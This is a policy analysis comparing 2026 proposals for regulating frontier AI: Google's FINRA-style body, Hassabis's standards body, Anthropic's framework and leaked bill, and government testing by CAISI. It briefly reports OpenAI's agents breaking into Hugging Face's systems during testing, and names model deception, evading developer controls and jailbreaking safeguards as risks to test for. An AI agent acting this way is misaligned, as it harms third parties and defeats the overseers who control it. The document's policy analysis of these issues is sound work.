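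The SEC can overrule FINRA. Suppose FINRA wants brokers to record their calls with customers. It drafts a rule and files it with the SEC, which takes public comments and then approves or rejects it. If FINRA later fines a firm for breaking the rule, the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, host Kevin Frazier and Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, discussed how the SEC has gradually increased its control over FINRA (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Frazier wondered whether an AI version would become another slow government agency. Walker replied that its designers should learn from such bodies but didn't offer a specific safeguard.

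Frazier also asked whether a FARO would be constitutional. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body have the final say on expulsion. A FARO that could keep a model off the market would probably need similar government review.

Google names several other precedents, some of which fit better than others. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation is a good match because it writes binding standards for power grids and a federal commission approves them. The American Medical Association fits poorly, since doctors don't have to belong to it and state boards license them.

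### What Google and Hassabis would copy

| | FINRA | Google's FARO | Hassabis's Standards Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | AI industry | Mostly the AI industry |
| Who belongs | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores |
| Board | More public than industry members | Independent and industry members, in unstated proportions | Mostly independent |
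| Federal supervisor | SEC | Perhaps Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Unnamed |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's staff | Outside auditors | The body itself, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the industry | Unstated | Later, no US release without a pass |

Google describes bodies like FINRA as subject to the "ultimate veto" of a government agency, so the FARO's supervisor could presumably strike down its rules. The FARO could pay market salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Its employees could also hold security clearances, which would let them use classified information about threats. Google wanted the FARO to work alongside, rather than replace, programmes that give national security agencies early access to some models.

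The FARO would have far fewer members than FINRA, which regulates about 3,000 firms and can lose the fees of almost any one of them without much trouble. There are only about five frontier developers. If they shared the FARO's costs equally, one company withholding its payment would cut the budget by about a fifth. It would also be hard to find industry directors who were not judging their own employer or a direct rival. Neither Google nor Hassabis addresses this.

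### From published frameworks to audits of substance

Google would start by checking companies' procedures and move on to checking their models:

1. Each developer publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework sets levels of risk with matching safeguards, and covers the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical incidents, and internal oversight.
2. Every year, an independent auditor under contract to the company checks whether it followed its framework. The report goes to the FARO.
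3. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company attests to the FARO that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate standards for testing and reducing risk.
4. Once the FARO has adopted technical standards, independent auditors check the models against them.

Until the technical standards exist, Google's proposal adds little to the California and Illinois laws. Audits against those standards would be a big step because a company could no longer pass just by following a weak framework. But Google gives no date for the audits and writes only that developers "could be required" to undergo them. It doesn't say whether a company could release a model that failed an audit, or what the penalty would be for a false attestation.

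Google also wants three protections for companies in these audits. Auditors would see fixed sets of documents, such as model cards, which would keep audits consistent and reduce the risk of leaking trade secrets. A company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report. The final report would go to the FARO confidentially, so attackers and competitors couldn't use it.

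Suppose a company's framework promises a biological weapons test after every major update, and the company skips one. A model card might not mention the missing test, so an auditor who saw only the standard documents might not notice. If the auditor did notice, the company could run the test late and promise to do better. Google doesn't say whether the final report would still record the lapse, and the public would not see the report either way. Both the auditor and the public would see more under the Illinois audits.

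Letting a company correct mistakes in a draft audit is fair. The protections would do less harm if auditors could request more records and the final report showed the original finding next to the correction.

### Hassabis's test before release

Hassabis thinks that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away, and that progress is outpacing people's understanding of the technology. His Standards Body would therefore begin with the models themselves.

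At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. It could also test for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Google's paper is narrower here because its proposed definition of a frontier model covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

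Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that companies couldn't tune their models to do well on them. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", any frontier model, including foreign and open models, would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This requirement would have much the same effect as a licence to deploy, which OpenAI and Microsoft asked for in 2023. Hassabis doesn't say what would count as a pass or who would decide that the tests were ready.

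He expects the binding stage to follow quickly, but the history of the power grid suggests it could take a long time. Grid reliability standards were voluntary for decades until Congress made them mandatory in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

The essay says only that the board should include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted a majority of the board to be independent, including winners of the Turing Award (the top prize in computer science). He hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026.

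Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". A joint slowdown would be easier to defend under antitrust law if a federally supervised body coordinated it than if rivals agreed to it privately, though Congress would probably have to authorise it explicitly. Hassabis did not say who would call for the slowdown or whether a company could refuse.

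The two plans would differ in how they treat a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon, if its developer had followed a weak framework exactly. In Google's early stages, the auditor would find nothing wrong. In Hassabis's voluntary stage, the testers would probably discover the danger, but the company could release the model anyway. His plan would keep the model off the US market only once passing the tests became compulsory. Google doesn't seem to have adopted Hassabis's stricter version. Two weeks after the essay, Walker was still calling the company's approach "light-touch".

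### The case for speed and expertise

Google's main argument is still that experts can update technical standards faster than a legislature can amend a law, as it argued in 2025. The CFR paper accepts that the people who can test the most advanced models increasingly work at private companies.

These are good reasons for flexible rules and high salaries, but weaker reasons for giving companies seats on the board. Congress could charge developers a levy and let an independent body use it to hire the same experts. Congress already lets the SEC pay more than the usual government scale, although matching AI companies' salaries would cost far more.

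Another advantage of published rules is predictability, because a company would at least know beforehand which tests its model faced. In June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without any established procedure. Hassabis told Axios that this was "a bit of a wake-up call".

### Money, secrecy and access

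The CFR authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable if its designers settle some difficult questions at the start.

One is funding. They compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products. But developers couldn't switch to a more generous regulator, as banks could with rating agencies, because there would be only one and it would be compulsory. The comparison fits Google's auditors better, because companies would hire them directly.

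Nguyen and colleagues would split the work into three parts. Only money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, while companies could pay for shared testing tools. Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models, for instance the research organisation RAND together with a civil rights nonprofit. This would protect the standards well, but Nguyen and colleagues don't say where the outside money would come from.

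An AI regulator would face a secrecy problem that FINRA never has, because FINRA's inspections don't produce information that is itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. Keeping everything classified could turn it into a branch of the intelligence services, but avoiding classified work could make it miss dangers that an adversary would then find first. One suggested solution is a small group with clearances and three levels of disclosure, agreed in advance: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified technical details. This would tell the public more than Google's confidential reports would, without having to show attackers how to exploit a weakness.

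Each company currently decides whether to grant access to its models, one release at a time. Another proposal is for multi-year agreements that tie a company's funding to access, so that it can't quietly withdraw either one. The agreements would also cover models in internal use. This is a valuable addition because Google's attestation and Hassabis's review are both tied to release. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, so neither check would necessarily have happened in time.

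The last major problem the paper raises is measurement. Models become too capable for the tests, evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a company may change a model after testing it. The paper therefore proposes certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and describing early evaluations as provisional. This is closer to Google's position than to that of Hassabis, whose proposal requires models to pass tests that don't yet exist. But certifying processes brings back the problem of the weak framework unless someone also sets minimum standards.

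### Who controls the regulator

In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism and media at the University of Alabama, is more worried about the companies' influence. Google wants the FARO's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe argues that this could make a cautious regulator look like a threat to the country's competitiveness. A regulator should be able to delay a system when the evidence is incomplete.

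Gondwe suggests that members who represent the public interest hold a majority on the board, that the law require companies to fund the FARO, and that someone independent administer the money. Gondwe also suggests publishing summaries of the audits and limiting officials' moves between the FARO and the companies it regulates. None of these safeguards would stop the FARO from hiring experts or updating its rules quickly, so Google could accept them without giving up its main argument.

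More broadly, he objects that Google divides harms into two groups and creates a new institution for only one of them. A person may lose work through many small automated decisions, none of which clearly breaks a law. This is a good argument for updating employment and consumer law, but a weaker one against the FARO, since experts on biological weapons have no special ability to judge hiring software.

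Google and Hassabis hope other countries will adopt the American approach. Google wants governments to accept a model automatically once the FARO has verified it. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allies would trust a body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments. Gondwe points out that African, Asian and Latin American countries may care more about other risks, such as poor performance in local languages, and wants them to help write international standards from the start.

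The federal supervisor may also be a problem. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore pressure the FARO through the official who oversees it.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, prefers the model of international accounting standards. In 1973, accountants' professional bodies set up a committee to write these standards, and for decades it worked like a club. After the SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it reformed, a new board took over in 2001. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than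 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

This would make it harder for a president to rewrite the safety rules. But government would still matter because accounting standards bind companies only where the law requires them, and the board became independent only after pressure from the SEC.

### How rival developers responded

Claims Journal reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had praised Hassabis's recommendations. Hassabis told Axios that the other major lab leaders agreed "at a high level". They could still disagree about who should have the final authority, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a government agency that could block unsafe models.

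On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models doesn't resolve this objection, because a smaller company that later reached the frontier would have to follow rules its established rivals had shaped.

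By the end of September, the three companies were planning to go ahead without the government. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report by The Information that they hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order to provide it did not get enough support within the administration. The new body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors. The companies had not decided how the body would enforce any of this.

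On 29 September the same three companies, along with Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety practices, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. FINRA is effective because brokers must join and obey it to stay in business. Without a law to back it, the planned authority would lack that power, and an AI company that disliked one of its decisions could leave.

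## A government power to block dangerous models: Anthropic's framework of 2026

Anthropic proposed a federal veto over AI models on 10 June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint rejected one. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, an outline for a law, describes how a government could stop a company from releasing dangerous models or limit the use of those already released. Dario Amodei argued for this power in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same day. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything policymakers in Washington were seriously considering.

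In his essay, Amodei wrote that the government should have the power to "block or deter" the release of models with unacceptable risks. The framework is less firm, since it offers several ways to do this and lets governments start with something milder. A draft bill that leaked in October showed how Anthropic would write these options into law, and many AI safety advocates thought it was much too weak.

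### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

Amodei compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His main example of a regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under a similar system for AI, outsiders would test the most capable models, and the government would block or reverse a release that did not meet high safety standards. The testers could work for a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

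Amodei took seriously the usual objections that regulators often lack the information to weigh a technology's drawbacks against its benefits, and that its effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He still wanted binding rules. He added that the most powerful systems might soon look more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that governments might then need stricter measures than he was proposing.

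The framework is less strict than the comparison suggests. The FAA must approve the design of a new airliner before it carries passengers, and new medicines need similar approval. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without anyone's permission. The government would act only after a violation, so its power would be more like a product recall than a licence. It could still forbid a company with an uncorrected violation from releasing any more of its most capable models.

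### What developers would have to report

Developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic included automated research because it could speed up or worsen the other dangers. The list leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear threats named in Anthropic's 2025 proposal. Anthropic limited it to risks it considered severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The duties would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, by companies with large AI revenues or research budgets.

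The main new document is a public risk report, due at least every six months. It would cover every model the company offers to outsiders, plus any substantially riskier model it uses internally. For each risk, the company would explain what its models can do, how that could lead to harm, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains.

Anthropic says the public version should let readers reach a conclusion about the overall risk similar to that of someone who has seen all of the company's information. A report that removed the important test results and simply stated that the risk was low would not meet this standard. The 2025 proposal did not include such a standard.

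A company would have to tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or of discovering facts that gave it good reason to suspect one. Theft of a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt, which is an improvement on California's SB 53. The definition otherwise follows California's closely, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which happened a month after the framework was published.

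Developers would also need a security programme that protects their models against hackers and their own staff. They would regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses, then tell the government what kinds they had found and whether they had fixed them.

Fines would increase with repeated violations and with a company's global annual revenue, but Anthropic does not propose a percentage. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. At that rate it would take in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about eight minutes. A fine of 1% of revenue would be $650 million, enough to matter even to a company of that size.

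### What the evaluator could see and publish

Within six months of the proposed law's passage, each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator. Anthropic wants this evaluator to assess the actual risk, whereas the Illinois law requires only a procedural audit.

The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, use the company's most capable models, and question the company. It would then publish a review of whether the risk report gave enough information, reasoned carefully and made only appropriate redactions. The review would also state any disagreement with the company's main conclusions, especially on the level of risk.

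The evaluators' right to publish is one of the strongest parts of the framework. They could generally publish what they liked, including complaints about how the company treated them during the review, but could not reveal confidential information such as a model's design. Under Google's confidential audits, the public would not learn of any such dispute.

A company would normally choose its own evaluator. To discourage "evaluator shopping", the search for a lenient one, Anthropic suggests several remedies:

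- Government agencies could rate evaluators, for example on how rigorously they reason in their published reviews.
- Highly rated evaluators could go to developers by random assignment, particularly when the stakes are high.
- Evaluators could come under a licensing system and have to disclose their income, shareholdings and other ties to AI companies.
- Pooled funding could pay for their work, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer.

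Random assignment would probably do the most to prevent companies from shopping for an evaluator, because they wouldn't choose their own. Ratings alone could help a company find the most lenient acceptable evaluator. Anthropic suggests these measures without requiring any particular one, but it does recommend that evaluators certify their independence.

Another weakness is that independent reviews could lag behind new models. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be up to six months old. If a company released a much more capable model the day after a review, it would have to publish a system card, but months could pass before an independent review covered the model. Amodei's essay calls for third-party testing of models above the compute threshold, which sounds more like a check on each model. Legislators could fix this by requiring a new review whenever a company releases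 a substantially more capable model.

### The enforcement menu

Anthropic recommends fines, a ban on false statements and protection for whistleblowers under any system of enforcement. It lists the power to block separately, among "possible approaches". In the version it describes, a government agency would read the published reports and look for any of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete and publish a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
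2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The developer's own assessment, or the independent evaluation, found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek a fine against the company for releasing a model without adequate safeguards. It could also seek to bar the company from releasing more covered models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek to make the company restrict a model already in use.

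Several optional safeguards would limit the agency. Legislators could require it to sue for any remedy instead of imposing one itself. They could also bar it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, so that it could act only on the listed violations. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whoever made them, and a developer could challenge its decisions through a fast court appeal.

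Legislators could combine these remedies and safeguards in different ways. They could also begin with a lighter system and strengthen it as models became more capable and evaluators more experienced. Since Anthropic asks for a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, a law that relied on fines could fit the framework. This flexibility might make a law easier to pass, but two governments that adopted the framework could end up with very different powers.

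### How a disputed case would work

Suppose a developer publishes a risk report on 1 March that rates the biological risk from its newest model as low. Its evaluator finds a way past the safeguards and gets serious help with making a dangerous virus. On 1 April the evaluator publishes a review concluding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Under a version of the law that requires the agency to go to court, the case might proceed like this:

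1. **The agency checks the finding.** The violation concerns models "as deployed", with their safeguards active. If the evaluator had tested a special version without safeguards, its result would show what a thief could do with the model, but would not be enough to establish this violation.
2. **The agency chooses a remedy.** It could seek a fine or a ban on the company's next release. Because this danger is extreme, it asks for an order that limits the model's help with virology to approved laboratories.
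3. **The agency sues.** If the danger is imminent, the law could allow a temporary restriction at once. The restriction would end after a set period, perhaps 30 days, unless the court upheld it.
4. **The developer responds.** It might argue that it has fixed the weakness since the test, or that the model only repeated what any textbook contains.
5. **The court decides.** If it agrees with the agency, the restriction stays until the developer corrects the problem. If it agrees with the developer, the restriction ends.

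If legislators had instead let the agency impose remedies itself, the developer would have to restrict the model before appealing, so a delay in court would hurt the company. If the agency had to win in court first and could not impose a temporary restriction, a delay would leave a dangerous model available.

The framework does not specify what the court would have to decide. Read literally, it makes an evaluator's finding of significant risk the violation, so the court might only have to confirm that the evaluator made that finding. A single mistaken evaluator could then take a safe model off the market. If the court instead had to decide whether the model was dangerous, a judge with no training in biology would have to settle a dispute between experts. A panel of technical advisers could help the judge, but Anthropic does not propose one.

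### When the evaluator is too lenient

Now suppose the evaluator misses the weakness and agrees that the risk is low, but government scientists later discover it. If the law forbids the agency to act on its own assessment, the agency cannot treat the weakness as a violation, however good the evidence.

The agency could still challenge the evaluation. If the evaluator had spent only two days on the model or knew little about biology, the agency could object and try to delay the company's next release until someone did the work properly. This would work against an obviously poor evaluator, but not against a qualified, independent one that had enough time and still made a mistake.

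The FAA is not under this limit. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, but after two crashes killed 346 people, it grounded the aircraft in March 2019 based on its own reading of the evidence. An AI agency with the limited discretion in Anthropic's menu would have to wait for the developer or an evaluator to agree with its reading before it could act.

Legislators could solve this by leaving out the limit, which is optional. They could also have the government do the evaluations, and Anthropic would ideally like an agency to have that ability. A government finding would then count as the independent evaluation, but the limit would no longer protect companies much from the government's own view of the risk.

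A better solution might be to let the agency order a second evaluation from a highly rated evaluator chosen at random. The agency would not judge the risk itself, but one lenient evaluator could no longer prevent a dangerous model from being blocked. The law would need a short deadline for the second evaluation and a rule for when the two evaluators disagree.

### Whether officials could abuse the power

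Amodei thought that neither governments nor companies could safely have complete control of advanced AI. He wanted any power to block models to include protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Two days after he published the essay, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two of its models. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter article that opposes licensing for AI models, objected that a few officials had acted on concerns they did not explain. It called for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the government's move "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious", but suggested that the action might help Anthropic because other companies now wanted a more predictable process.

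Anthropic's safeguards would make it harder to use the new power in this way. Officials would have to point to a published finding or a specific failure, and the affected company could object if officials had ignored an equally capable rival. But the safeguards would not apply to export controls, so unless Congress limited those too, officials could still use them when the new procedure was too slow or the evidence too weak.

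An agency could also abuse the new power by threatening to delay a company's next model over a minor omission in a risk report. An incomplete report might count as a violation, and the framework does not clearly reserve bans for serious violations. The agency could also pressure evaluators if it rated or licensed them. A law could reduce these dangers by matching each remedy to the seriousness of the violation and having a separate body rate the evaluators.

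### Critics who think it goes too far

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. As Kahn reports, Sacks predicted that testing and approval would involve long queues, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same limits. He also accused Anthropic of promoting rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, often by exempting them.

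The objection about queues applies more to Amodei's comparison with the FAA than to the framework, which does not require approval before release. Delays could still occur if there were too few qualified evaluators to finish the required reviews on time.

Kahn mostly defended regulation. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant example is a fair reply to the idea that regulation must destroy competition. The China example is less convincing, because a labelling rule does not keep a powerful model off the market.

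Sacks's point about China also shows the limits of any national power to block models. The US government could do little about a foreign model that anyone can download. The second half of the framework would help by preparing society for attacks "wherever the capability originates". Anthropic proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers, and keeping a reserve of equipment that electricity and water companies would need after a destructive cyberattack. It also wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now.

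Other critics focused on Anthropic's motives. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the framework would also help Anthropic build credibility with investors before a possible public share offering. That may be true, but investors might also prefer a law that made the company's products very hard to withdraw. Several critics saw signs of an interest in such a law in the bill that leaked in October.

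### The leaked bill of October 2026

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

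*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes how the power would work. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. It would also have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

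| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking | Any of four violations, including a finding of significant risk | An imminent risk above a set number of casualties or amount of damage |
| Who decides | The agency or a court, as legislators choose | A federal court |
| Who qualifies evaluators | Possible government standards, ratings or licences | Evaluators certify themselves |
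| Updating the rules | A possible role for agency rulemaking | No power for Commerce to set standards for evaluators or safe models |

The draft thus included some of the strongest safeguards against government abuse but omitted much of the protection against lenient evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, would set standards for evaluators. Hashim still considered Anthropic's draft better than that bill on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

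The draft would also be hard to update, because Congress would have to pass a new law to correct mistakes in its requirements. Amodei had warned about fixed lists of requirements in June, in a footnote about Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. Amodei wrote that the least useful requirements could easily take up 95% of the compliance work while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list.

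Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had turned the framework's ideas into bill text at policymakers' request, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He argued that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial, but that the bar should not be so high that the government could never use the power. He compared the procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said that the threshold for harm came from California law.

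California uses the same figures for deaths and damage, but to define the risks that companies must assess and report, and it does not require those risks to be imminent. The framework's imminence requirement could make the blocking power hard to use against a biological threat, because a terrorist might need months to turn a model's advice into a weapon. By the time the attack was clearly imminent, blocking the model might achieve nothing.

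Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He noted that in workplace emergencies, the law Cimino had cited lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. He also doubted that the Commerce Department could make a good case of its own, since its only information from inside the company would probably come from the evaluator the developer chose.

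The June framework already contained a reasonable compromise between these views, a temporary restriction that ends unless a court upholds it. A judge could still decide the case independently, but people would not be exposed to the danger in the meantime. The government would also need its own access to the model, or it might lack the evidence to win.

By 20 October Anthropic had promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risks. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. Cimino said new wording would make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and rules on a developer's ability to shut down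 a model. He was also open to changing the threshold for harm and to further discussion of the standard of proof. The draft left out the proposals in Amodei's more recent essay on pacing AI development because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

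## What developers asked of government testing institutes

A government needs its own evidence to block a dangerous model, and in the United States the obvious source is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing institute. Since 2024, developers have asked for CAISI to play a growing role. They first wanted a permanent source of technical help, then a single office to deal with in Washington. By 2026, OpenAI wanted CAISI to examine the most capable models whether or not their developers agreed, and Anthropic wanted to allow bans based on an independent evaluator's findings. CAISI's budget has not kept up with these requests. In June 2026, the government restricted models from two companies before it had finished writing a procedure for reviewing them.

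### Money and permanence: the requests of 2024

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, so a later president could close it without asking Congress. Its supporters wanted Congress to pass a statute that made the institute permanent and defined its job, and to fund it with a yearly appropriation, which usually comes in a separate law.

In April 2024, more than 80 organisations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund all the AI work in the budget request of NIST, the parent agency of the US AI Safety Institute, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024). A letter in July supported the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would have made the institute permanent by writing it into law. More than 45 organisations backed the bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators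 Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and ITI, a technology trade association, organised the letter, and Amazon was among the companies that signed it.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a third letter. ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) used it to urge Congress to act before the end of the year, warning that other countries might otherwise write the rules for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* describes a coalition of more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, ranging from very large technology firms to campaigners for stricter safeguards.

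These groups could agree partly because an institute that tests models and writes standards, but can't refuse a release, would burden developers little. It would also offer them knowledge they can't get elsewhere, since the government holds classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. A respected American institute might also spare them separate tests in every country where they do business. Google openly asked for this relief in 2025.

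Congress did not pass the bill. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, as the institute's supporters had feared, but the institute survived under a new name. In June 2026, OpenAI was still asking Congress to make it permanent.

### What the testing agreements give the government

While the letters were circulating, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. NIST announced the agreements on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would work with the companies to study how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart.

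Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to fit the new administration's priorities. It gives more detail than the 2024 notice about what the testers receive:

- Developers often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.
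- Testing can take place in classified settings.
- Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and they give regular feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary. Neither announcement mentions a minimum period of access, a duty to fix problems the testers find, or a power to delay a release. Meta appears in neither announcement.

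A good institute would test a model both without safeguards and in the version that the public will use. The first test shows the most that a thief could get from the model, and the second shows how hard the safeguards are to defeat. In its 2026 plan, OpenAI wanted CAISI to judge the public version.

### From a single contact to a required examiner

In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a single point of contact in the federal government. For a developer, one contact means fewer copies of a secret model in government hands and less risk of contradictory advice. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, met the request, at least formally, when he made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and research on commercial AI. The White House's AI Action Plan then gave CAISI seventeen tasks, according to NIST, including security research, national security evaluations and analysis of foreign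 competition.

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed giving CAISI more influence inside the government. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Security and scientific agencies would immediately lend CAISI staff and data, and researchers could take temporary government posts. OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to allow frontier systems on government computers only after a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate without giving CAISI a veto. But OpenAI's wording requires only an evaluation, so a system with a bad result could apparently still qualify.

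The other proposals that summer relied less on CAISI. The table compares them with the executive order President Trump signed the day OpenAI published its blueprint.

| | Who tests | Required? | Time limit | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | Yes, once CAISI is ready | Set by law, length unstated | The public | The developer decides and publishes its response |
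| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, possibly including a government agency | Yes | Regular reviews, not tied to each release | The public, except for confidential details | Possibly a fine, a ban on further releases or limits on a model in use |
| Google | The developer, later also outside auditors | Attestation yes, audits of models perhaps later | None stated | The FARO, in confidence | Unstated |
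| Hassabis | A new standards body with federal agencies | Voluntary at first | Up to 30 days before release | The body and federal agencies | Later, no release in the United States |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, led by the security services | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The government, and developers "as appropriate" | Unstated |

Anthropic and Hassabis would attach the most serious consequences to a bad result, and neither would have CAISI decide alone.

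### Whether CAISI could do the work

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, $10 million of this came from Congress and $5 million from a federal technology fund. The fund's share is temporary, since it is half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

Two estimates of what CAISI needs are each more than four times its budget. IFP, a think tank, put the cost of the institute's existing tasks under the Action Plan at $84 million a year or more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an enlarged institute that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up, largely because it would need its own high-security computers. Both groups want a bigger institute, which gives them a reason to make high estimates.

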